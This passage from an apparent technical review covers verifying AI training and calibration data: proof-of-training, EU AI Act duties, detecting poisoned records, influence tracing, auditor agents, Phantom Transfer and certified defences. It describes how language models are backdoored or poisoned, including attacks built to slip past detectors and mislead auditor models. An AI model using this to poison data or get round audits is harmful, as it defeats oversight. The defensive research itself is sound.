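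AI models can help reconstruct a dataset's missing history, for example by comparing the dataset with its likely sources. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* advises caution because a model may invent a source or confirm what the investigator already suspects. A reconstructed record should at least be labeled as a reconstruction.

### Proving which data a model learned from

The hospital may also want to know which data the maker of its program used. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers typically made general claims about their training data that nobody could verify, especially for fine-tuning and preference data. A signed dataset is not enough to prove which data was used, because a developer could publish one file and train on another.

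It is easy to prove that a given calibration file produced a model's confidence adjustment or thresholds. An auditor with the model, the file and the code can refit the temperature or sort the nonconformity scores again and check that the result matches. Compression takes longer to repeat, but doing so is usually still practical if the developer has kept the exact text, software version and random settings. Repeating the whole training of a large language model would cost about as much as the original training.

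Proof of learning replaces a full repetition with spot checks. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a public trust that lends out data could use it to make sure that a developer trained on nothing else. The developer saves a series of records during training:

$$\{(W_i, I_i, A_i)\}_{i=0}^{T}$$

Here $W_i$ is the model's weights at point *i*, $I_i$ is a list of the data records used, and $A_i$ is anything else needed to resume training from there. The trust first tests whether the starting weights $W_0$ are random, because non-random weights could mean the developer had already trained the model on other data. It then picks some of the saved points, repeats the training from each with the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved weights. If the two differ too much, it rejects the proof.

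If the developer has fine-tuned an existing model, the starting weights will not be random. The verifier would instead compare their hash with that of the published model, but would learn nothing about the data used to train that model.

Spot checks work better against large deceptions than small ones. Suppose the developer divides training into 100 segments and the verifier reruns ten chosen at random. If the developer gave a false list of the training data for 20 segments, the verifier has a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one list is false, the chance is 10%. A backdoor may need only a few hundred poisoned documents, which could fit into a small number of segments.

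Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a broader goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier what data a set of weights was trained on. They add two techniques. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and so cannot later pick one that supports a false account. The verifier also checks whether the saved weights predict the listed records unusually well, as a model temporarily does just after training on a record. If the weights do not show this improvement for a listed record, the developer may not have used it. Together, their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proof of learning.

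The main practical obstacle is secrecy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the developer has to show the verifier the training data, weights and code. An alternative is membership inference, which uses a model's answers to estimate whether a particular record was in its training data. This needs less access but gives only statistical evidence. The paper also lists verifying that a developer did *not* use certain data as an open problem. Someone worried about a known poisoned file would want this check most.

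*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing the private data it used. The proof would link a fine-tuned model to records of where its data came from and to a policy on how that data may be used. A related idea is to certify a dataset's statistical properties without disclosing its records. A hospital could then prove that 10% of its calibration cases were children without showing anyone a scan, but this would not prove that the children's diagnoses were correct.

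### Duties under EU law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets quality standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems and requires suitable practices for managing those data, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The practices must cover how the data were collected, where they came from, how they were prepared (for example, by labelling and cleaning), and what they are assumed to measure. For personal data, they must also cover the original purpose of collection. The hospital's record would supply much of this information. Article 10 doesn't mention hashes or signatures.

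In the European Commission's text of the Act's definitions, validation data include data for tuning an AI system's "non-learnable parameters and its learning process". A conformal threshold fits this description well. A temperature is harder to classify, because engineers fit it to data much as they fit a model's weights in training. The distinction hardly matters for Article 10, which applies the same rules to training and validation data.

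The European Commission's text of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks that manipulate "the training data set (data poisoning)". Read literally, this does not cover a tampered validation file. The article's general rule might still cover it, because it requires systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems perform. However, an employee with permission to edit the file may not count as an unauthorised outsider. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in Article 15.

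Neither article applies yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The hospital's program would probably fall under the later date as a medical device. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not specify whether a new temperature or threshold would count as a significant change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the amendments partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

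A different duty already applies to general-purpose models such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the article's other documentation duties but not from this one. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list large public datasets and describe both public and private ones. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, according to slides from the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that oversees these models. From such a summary, a company could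 learn that a model's maker used a certain dataset, but not which version or whether the copy was intact.

Many summaries are missing or vague. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 summaries but could not find one for another 46 models that they believe need one. They grade summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). On a scale from A+ to F, 27 of the 64 summaries they had graded received a D+ or lower for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic. The grades measure how well the summaries serve the public, so a low grade does not mean that the training data were bad or that the developer keeps poor internal records. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and developers who don't comply risk fines.

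### Advice from government agencies

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is much more specific about hashes and signatures than the AI Act is, but nobody has to follow it. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says only that organisations are "encouraged" to review it.

Besides the checks in the hospital example, the guidance recommends that makers of web-based collections download their own data again from time to time and check it for changes. It suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance, because a supplier who has never looked for tampering could honestly say they know of none. For web pages that nobody has reviewed, one suggestion is to trust an image and caption only if the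 same pair appears on many different sites. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check it properly.

The May 2025 guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This recommendation looks weaker after later experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues, in which extra clean data did little to weaken backdoors and sometimes strengthened them.

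In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, and lists both among the supply-chain attacks on generative AI. These common terms help a hospital and its supplier agree on which attacks a contract covers. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary and says it sets no legal standard. The taxonomy also excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, so an organisation that used it as its only checklist would overlook ordinary labelling errors.

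### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The usual objection to detailed records is their cost. Hashes add little to it, since a SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes. The hashes for five billion images would fill 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images. It costs more to store every version of the data and to pay people to record what they did and investigate false alarms. For a calibration file of 500 scans, these costs are small enough that the hospital has little excuse for not keeping records. For web-scale data, a more serious objection is that legitimate images are lost when they no longer match their hashes, and researchers have not found a good way around this.

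Privacy is harder to reconcile with a permanent record, because a patient may have the right to have a scan deleted, while an append-only log is supposed to keep everything. The hospital can put only hashes in the log and store the scans elsewhere, so that it can delete a scan without altering the log. But someone can sometimes work out a short record from its hash. If a record consists of a six-digit patient number and one of ten diagnoses, there are only ten million possibilities, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds to find the match. The hospital should add a long random code to each record before hashing it, keep that code secret, and delete it together with the record. It can protect labellers by using code numbers instead of names in the log.

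Checking whether a dataset represents everyone may also require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity. EU law lets developers of high-risk systems process this information to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

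Companies also object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets, since competitors could copy a well-chosen fine-tuning set. They can keep the data private and publish a signed hash of it instead. The hash reveals practically nothing about a large file, but in a later dispute, a court or auditor can use it to check whether the file the company produces is the original. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also cover trade secrets in documents that developers give to the authorities.

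This objection is weak for many calibration sets, because a sample of 128 passages from a public collection is hardly a secret. Williams and Aletras recommended publishing such samples in full. The objection is stronger for expensive preference data, but some companies disclose a good deal even about their training data. The AI Accountability Lab gave both Pleias and Bria AI an A+ for usefulness, though they may have fewer secrets to protect than the largest developers.

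## Searching a dataset for bad records

A signed hash cannot reveal a mistake that was in the file before it was signed, and many datasets have no signed hash. Checking whether such data are sound requires searching the records. The obvious first step is to read a random sample.

### How many records to read

If a share ε of the records is bad and a reviewer reads *m* of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is

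$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If 1% of the records are bad, a reviewer who checks 299 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. If 3% are bad, 99 checks are enough. The number needed is roughly 3/ε, where ε is the fraction of records that are bad.

Poisoned records are much harder to find when they are rare. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If 250 of ten million records are poisoned, a reviewer has to read about 120,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. At a minute each, that takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The sample would contain only three of the 250 on average, so the reviewer would discover the poisoning but remove almost none of the poisoned records.

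Small files need slightly fewer checks than the formula gives, because each check leaves fewer records unchecked. If five of the hospital's 500 scans have wrong diagnoses, checking 225 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But that is nearly half the file, and the reviewer would probably find only two or three of the five, so the hospital might as well check all 500. One person could also read all of the usual compression sample, 128 passages containing about 200,000 words, in about 13 hours.

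The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad record they inspect. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs 598 checks instead of 299, and if bad records look the same as good ones, no number of checks is enough. Random inspection therefore works well for finding common, visible errors and for checking small calibration sets, but it is nearly useless against rare poisoned records in a large dataset.

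### Labels that contradict a model

Confident learning uses a model to decide which labels people should recheck. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three and have it predict the fourth. Repeat until every record has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each label, take the records that carry it and average the probability the model gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
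3. For each record, find the labels whose probabilities reach their thresholds and take the most probable one. Flag the record if this differs from its recorded label.
4. Remove the flagged records, or have someone check them.

Suppose the thresholds are 70% for pneumonia and 90% for healthy. The method flags a scan labelled healthy if the model gives it a 75% probability of pneumonia. It does not flag a scan labelled pneumonia if the model gives it an 85% probability of being healthy, because this model usually gives healthy scans an even higher probability. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about one label than another.

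In one test, the researchers changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. The method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged images raised the accuracy of a network trained on the data from 78% to 79% to about 91%. Errors that people make naturally are harder to judge. Of 500 flagged ImageNet photographs that the researchers checked, 58% had a real problem, such as a plain mistake, several valid labels or overlapping categories. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not closely match those that people recognise.

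Deleting every flagged record is especially risky in a calibration set. Some flagged labels are correct but belong to cases that are hard for the model, and these cases have the highest nonconformity scores. Deleting them would lower a conformal threshold, just as an intruder's deletions would. The hospital should have radiologists recheck the flagged scans and correct only the wrong diagnoses.

The theory behind the method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, as do some of the corrections for conformal thresholds. The method also depends on the model disagreeing with the wrong label. If the model used for the search makes the same confident mistakes as the program, the method would probably miss labels that an intruder changed to match those mistakes.

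### Records that look unusual inside the model

As a neural network processes a record, it computes long lists of numbers called internal representations, which are similar for records the network treats alike. Several tests use these representations to look for poisoned records. A clustering test divides the records that share a label into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. A spectral test finds the direction in which the representations vary most and flags the records farthest along it. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after few splits.

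All of these tests assume that poisoned records have different representations from clean ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that these tests stop a broad range of attacks, but that an attacker who knows about them can design poison that blends in with the clean records.

Some researchers question whether a planted trigger differs from an ordinary feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. After training, a hat on a picture of something else made the model more likely to answer "cat". A dataset that nobody has tampered with might also contain many cats in hats. Even in the unaltered ImageNet collection, tennis balls work as a trigger, because adding one to another picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". Without some assumption about the data or the attack, a detector has no basis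 for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an additional example changes the model's answers most. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. Their detector worked against a variety of standard attacks on images, but an attacker who accepts a weaker trigger might evade it.

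Poison in fine-tuning text can be harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text-anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on one such attack, and most configurations found no poisoned examples.

### Tracing bad behaviour to records

Influence estimates start from something the model does and look for the records responsible. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), they approximate how a model's output would change if a training example were added or removed, which avoids retraining the model for every record. The classical formula for the influence of record *m* on a behaviour φ is

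$$-\,\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m$$

Here $\nabla\phi$ is the direction of weight change that increases the behaviour fastest, and $-\nabla\ell_m$ is the direction in which training on the record moves the weights. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the overall training error, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the model can change with little effect on that error. Computing *H* for a large model takes so much computation that researchers approximate it or leave it out and measure only the angle between the two directions. Suppose a model has two weights and the bad behaviour increases fastest when only the first one rises. Without *H*, a record that moves the weights by (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8, one that moves them by (0, 1) scores zero, and one that moves them by (−1, 0) scores −1 because it counteracts the behaviour.

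Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested such scores by retraining models. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which also made it give harmful answers to other questions. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained 12 new models for each way.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
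|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | about 45% |
| The 20% rated least harmful by the classifier | about 47% |

The scores contain information that the classifier misses, but a fall of five points is a modest improvement. The remaining examples were also bad advice, and training on a random 5% of the set made a model about as misaligned as training on all of it. Finding the worst records may therefore do little good while many similar ones remain.

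In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, the classifier ranked a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time. Influence scores put such pairs in the right order 91.7% of the time, yet filtering by influence still worked better. How harmful a record looks is different from how much it changes the model. That effect also depends on the model, and Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples varied between model families and sizes.

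*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing small, influential subsets of a real post-training dataset also reduced misalignment. Simpler comparisons of representations were often sufficient when the training data closely resembled the test questions.

The main practical difficulty is choosing a behaviour to trace, because an engineer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no bad answers to start from. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, instead shortlists records with unusually high influence on 1,000 clean documents and then checks the meaning of those records. This method needs trustworthy documents and assumes that poisoned records have an outsized effect. The formula also scores records one at a time, whereas the poisoned lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments worked only when combined with clean ones.

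Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using one kind of method alone may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A data supplier in a dispute would have a reason to do this.

### When an effective attack must be detectable

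An engineer who has a trusted dataset can compare the suspect one with it. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with conformal prediction. For a given case, the engineer uses the clean data to make one prediction set and the suspect data to make another, and flags the case if the two sets have no answer in common.

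For a scan with the intruder's mark in the corner, the clean data might give the set "pneumonia or fluid on the lungs" and the suspect data only "healthy". Two sets should rarely have no answer in common by accident. If each contains the true answer at least 95% of the time and the two are independent, both contain it at least 0.95² = 90.25% of the time, so they can have no answer in common in at most 9.75% of cases.

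In the paper, an attack is effective at a given threshold if the clean data rule out the attacker's answer and the poisoned data leave only that answer. The two sets of remaining answers then cannot overlap, so every effective attack is detectable. The proof depends heavily on this definition, and an attack that falls slightly short of it may still do harm. The theorem also requires exchangeable clean data and a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not apply to free-form chatbot replies. It covers attackers who alter existing records but not those who add new ones.

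The researchers tested the method on images that neither model had seen in training. The attacker's mark was a small patch. The rows show attacks of different strengths.

| Images | Attack success rate | Marked images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
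| Traffic signs | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Stronger attacks were easier to detect, as the theory suggests. But an attack that succeeded 69% of the time, often enough to satisfy many attackers, escaped detection on nearly half of the marked images.

These experiments used the dataset from before the attack as their clean data. A hospital that still had that copy could use it and would not need the method. The method is more useful for checking later additions to a file the hospital already trusts, although nobody yet knows how much clean data the method needs.

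Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can find every kind of backdoor without information about the attacker, unless the data can take very few possible values. This is consistent with the guarantee from Esfandiari and colleagues, because that guarantee depends on having clean data and on a narrow definition of an effective attack. A supplier who advertises a detector for all poisoning without stating any assumptions is promising something impossible.

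### Review by a language model

Language models can read far more records than people can, and they can investigate anything suspicious. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fine-tuning dataset and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, then asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight known attacks and five harmless datasets, auditing each 20 times. Ordinary content filters missed the attacks because every record in them looked harmless on its own.

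| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Read individual records | 23.1% |
| Use all the tools | 56.2% |

Reading the data helped the auditor decide how to test the model. For example, it could find a suspected trigger in the records and then check whether the trigger made the finished model answer harmful questions. Summaries of the whole dataset also helped the auditor find an attack hidden in 1% of the records, which it tended to miss when it read only a few.

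A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high if attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 fine-tuning datasets and 100 are malicious. The auditor would detect about 56 of the malicious datasets but also flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from repeated audits of only five harmless datasets. Some of the false alarms in those audits were arguably justified, since even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

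Combining audits reduced the false alarms. When an auditor could only read records and question the models, it detected 5.6% of attacks at the strictest setting, which allowed no false alarms. A second-level auditor that reviewed ten such audits before giving its own score detected 49.4%. Newer models may be better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, but attackers can write records to mislead the auditor, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed.

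Many developers already filter training data for quality. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues found that this filtering removes many overtly harmful examples but misses some that weaken a model's safety.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested many of these checks on poisoned datasets that looked like collections of short, ordinary answers. Models fine-tuned on these datasets came to favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers tried eleven treatments of the data, including a control that removed 10% of the records at random.

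One check searched for unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model as a judge. Both found every poisoned record in a standard attack with a conspicuous trigger word. On the *Phantom Transfer* datasets, the word check flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the records and the judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2%. On a clean dataset, they flagged 3.6% and 7.8%, so their flags were practically useless as evidence of this attack. The researchers then gave the judge an exact description of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, but it still flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned records. A judge with similar information had found every poisoned record in two other subtle attacks.

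The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the promoted subject as its favourite after fine-tuning. The rate was close to zero for models trained on clean data.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Remove what the informed judge flagged | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Have another model reword every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

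Rewording helped most, but the Stalin effect was the only one that nearly disappeared. After filtering with four tests based on representations, the effects still appeared at rates of 30% to 82% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison eliminated the Stalin effect in that model but left the other three effects at 34% to 56%. An ordinary defender would not have those examples.

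These datasets were harder to clean than most real ones would be. Unless stated otherwise, every record was poisoned, so removing half of them would still have left only poisoned records. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, this attack's effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number. So an outsider contributing a few hundred records to a large collection would probably achieve little with it. The attack is a greater concern when one supplier provides the whole dataset.

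Audits of the finished model sometimes worked better. When the researchers asked it directly about its favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for an untampered model. Petri, an automated audit tool, hardly distinguished the two models. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the auditor did not know the trigger.

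Audits of models, like searches of data, have to balance catching more tampering against raising more false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method meant to identify the task that an attacker has targeted in a fine-tuned model. At its most sensitive setting, the method identified the right task for 72 poisoned models. At a setting strict enough to clear all 30 models in one clean group, it did so for only 27, and it still falsely flagged one model in another count of 48.

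### Patterns that no single record shows

Fine-tuning adds up many small changes to a model's weights, so thousands of answers can give the model a preference even if each one leans towards it too slightly for a reader to notice. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in 50% of ordinary answers and 55% of poisoned ones. A reader who finds it in one answer learns almost nothing about whether that answer was poisoned. In 1,000 poisoned answers, however, it would appear about 550 times, which is more than three standard deviations above the 500 expected in ordinary answers.

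The reviewer would still have to know which phrase to count. About 16 of 10,000 equally common phrases in clean data would be that far from the expected number by chance. Draganov and colleagues have not identified the features that produce the effect in their data, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers could find them.

Other patterns become obvious once someone groups the records. In the earlier example, an attacker swapped 40 preference labels about a drug. Each swapped label could pass for one rater's odd opinion, but a reviewer who sorts the comparisons by subject will see that the inaccurate answer won 45 of the 50 about that drug. Grouping by source, labeller or date can reveal more patterns.

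Reading records one at a time works well for finding wrong diagnoses and openly harmful replies, but it gives little protection against clean-label attacks, in which every label looks right. Human reviewers should therefore also examine records in groups and compare them with data from a trusted source.

This comparison is much easier for confidence and threshold settings than for fine-tuning, because an engineer can recalculate a temperature or a conformal threshold within seconds. The hospital could leave out each clinic's scans in turn and see how much the setting changes. If removing one clinic changed the temperature from 1.1 to 1.6, the hospital should recheck that clinic's diagnoses first, although the clinic might just have unusual patients.

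## Limiting the damage from data that cannot be verified

Every check on data compares them with something the engineer already trusts. A hash check needs a trustworthy original, a search for wrong labels needs a model that does not share the errors, and many tests for poisoning need clean records. An engineer who doubts the clean records needs another source to check them against, and must then trust that source.

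Engineers usually stop this regress with a small reference set that they collect themselves and store separately. The hospital could take 200 scans directly from its own scanners, have two radiologists diagnose each one without seeing the program's answers, and store the scans and diagnoses where nobody who handles the calibration data can edit them. It would then rely on a few known people and a locked file instead of another dataset.

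### FLTrust's hundred examples

An early example comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of a model on their own records. Each client sends its changes to the weights, called an update, to a server, which averages the updates without seeing the records. One dishonest client can dominate the average by sending a huge update.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server 100 examples of its own. In each round, the server computes an update from these examples and gives every client a trust score:

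$$\mathrm{TS}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

Here $g_0$ is the server's update and $g_i$ is the client's. The fraction is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$, then averages the rescaled updates using the trust scores as weights.

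Suppose the model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). Three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (30, 40) and (−100, 0). The plain average is about (−23, 14), which pushes the first weight far in the wrong direction. FLTrust gives the clients scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, shrinks the second update to (0.6, 0.8), and produces a weighted average of about (0.71, 0.69).

In one test on handwritten digits, FLTrust's error rate was 5% without an attack and at most 6% when 20% of the clients were malicious. That held for five different attacks, including one designed against FLTrust. The server's 100 examples were enough to judge the clients' contributions, although a model trained on those examples alone had an error rate of 21%.

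### How large and how typical the set must be

Using more than 100 examples improved FLTrust only slightly, but an unbalanced set could make it fail. In the digit test, a balanced set had about 10% of its examples from each digit. With 40% from a single digit, the error rate under attack was no more than 8%. With 80% from a single digit, the error rate reached 90%, which is no better than guessing. When all the examples showed the same digit, the error rate was 80% even without an attacker.

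*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that other defences have assumed someone can verify between 100 and 10,000 clean images. Its method used 22 images from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned. The method discards training images that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. Against three attacks without triggers, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding under 2% of the training data. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random rather than by class, the method wrongly discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200.

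The method was weaker against backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time. It also requires someone to find two poisoned images first.

Reference images should also resemble the data the model learned from. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used clean images to remove backdoors from trained models. Clean images from the original training data preserved accuracy best, while synthetic images, images from another collection and even brightened images reduced it. Unfamiliar images sometimes removed a backdoor more completely, perhaps because they moved the weights further from the attacker's version. The hospital's 200 scans should therefore include images of children and images from every scanner it uses, and the hospital should not substitute a public collection of X-rays from elsewhere.

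### If the reference set is compromised too

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, mixed bad records into the reference sets of several existing defences.

| Purpose of the defence | Bad records | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 12.6% of the time | Attack succeeds 81.8% of the time |
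| Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

The third defence was still better than none, which gave 70% accuracy. The first was worse than guessing after a single bad image.

Even careful people can't reliably pick a clean set out of a suspect dataset. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were still correct. Zeng and colleagues automated the selection by searching for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Their program picked entirely clean sets under a wide range of the attacks known in 2022, but collecting new cases that the attacker could not have reached is safer.

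Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its 100 examples are poisoned, for instance by an insider. The hospital could have two teams collect separate reference sets and compare the results, so that an insider would have to alter both sets in the same way to avoid detection.

### Averages that resist a few false values

Without a trusted set, the engineer can still limit each contributor's influence. Suppose ten hospitals fit a temperature for the same program and share only that number. Nine report values from 1.2 to 1.4, averaging 1.31, and the tenth reports 9.0. The mean of all ten is 2.08, but the median is about 1.3, and so is the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. The engineer can calculate either one without knowing which hospital is lying, and the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half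 of the hospitals are dishonest.

The median works less well for a neural network, because the server calculates it separately for each weight. Attackers can choose values that look ordinary for each weight but together harm the model. In Cao and colleagues' digit-recognition test, attacks raised the error rate from 6% to as much as 90% with the median, and from 6% to 23% with the trimmed mean.

Robust averages also discount honest contributors whose data is unusual. If the tenth hospital treats only children and really needs a temperature of 2.0, its value has as little effect on the median as a false one would. The loss of accuracy can be large even when everyone is honest. On CIFAR-10, the median method had an error rate of 25% without any attack, compared with 16% for ordinary averaging.

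### Many models and a vote

If all the doubtful records are in one file, an engineer can divide them into 100 parts by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each part and use the answer most of them give. An altered record that reaches only one model can change only one vote. Majority prediction sets in conformal prediction use the same idea.

Suppose 70 models call a scan healthy and 30 call it pneumonia. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead by two, so 20 altered records could produce a 50–50 tie and 21 could reverse the result. With two possible answers, the number of altered records that the result is certain to survive is

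$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the loser, the brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not. This is a simple case of the rule in Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. The answer here is 20 or 19, depending on the tie rule. An attacker would probably need more, because each record would have to reach a different model that voted "healthy" and change its answer.

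Voting doesn't help against errors that occur throughout the file. If a program misread "no sign of pneumonia" in thousands of reports, all 100 models would learn the same error. The guarantee also covers few records compared with known attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models is certain to withstand only 49 or 50 poisoned records. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Guaranteeing a result against that many would take about 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data.

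*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to datasets in which one part is known to be clean. Only the rest has to be divided, so a clean reference set could be used for all the models.

### What certificates cover so far

The calculation above assumes that a single altered record can change a model's answer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's answer. With this method, ten models gave stronger guarantees than 1,000 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With ten models, half of the correctly classified test images were guaranteed to stay correctly classified even if an attacker changed 219 labels, compared with 173 labels for 1,000 models. A single model trained on all the data could still guarantee some correct answers against 1,000 changed labels,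 or 2% of the total.

These guarantees cover changed labels but not altered images. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though they become more accurate as real networks get wider. The settings that make the models hard to influence also keep them from fitting the data closely, which can reduce accuracy. Dividing the data can also reduce accuracy, as it did with Scholten and Günnemann's 100 classifiers.

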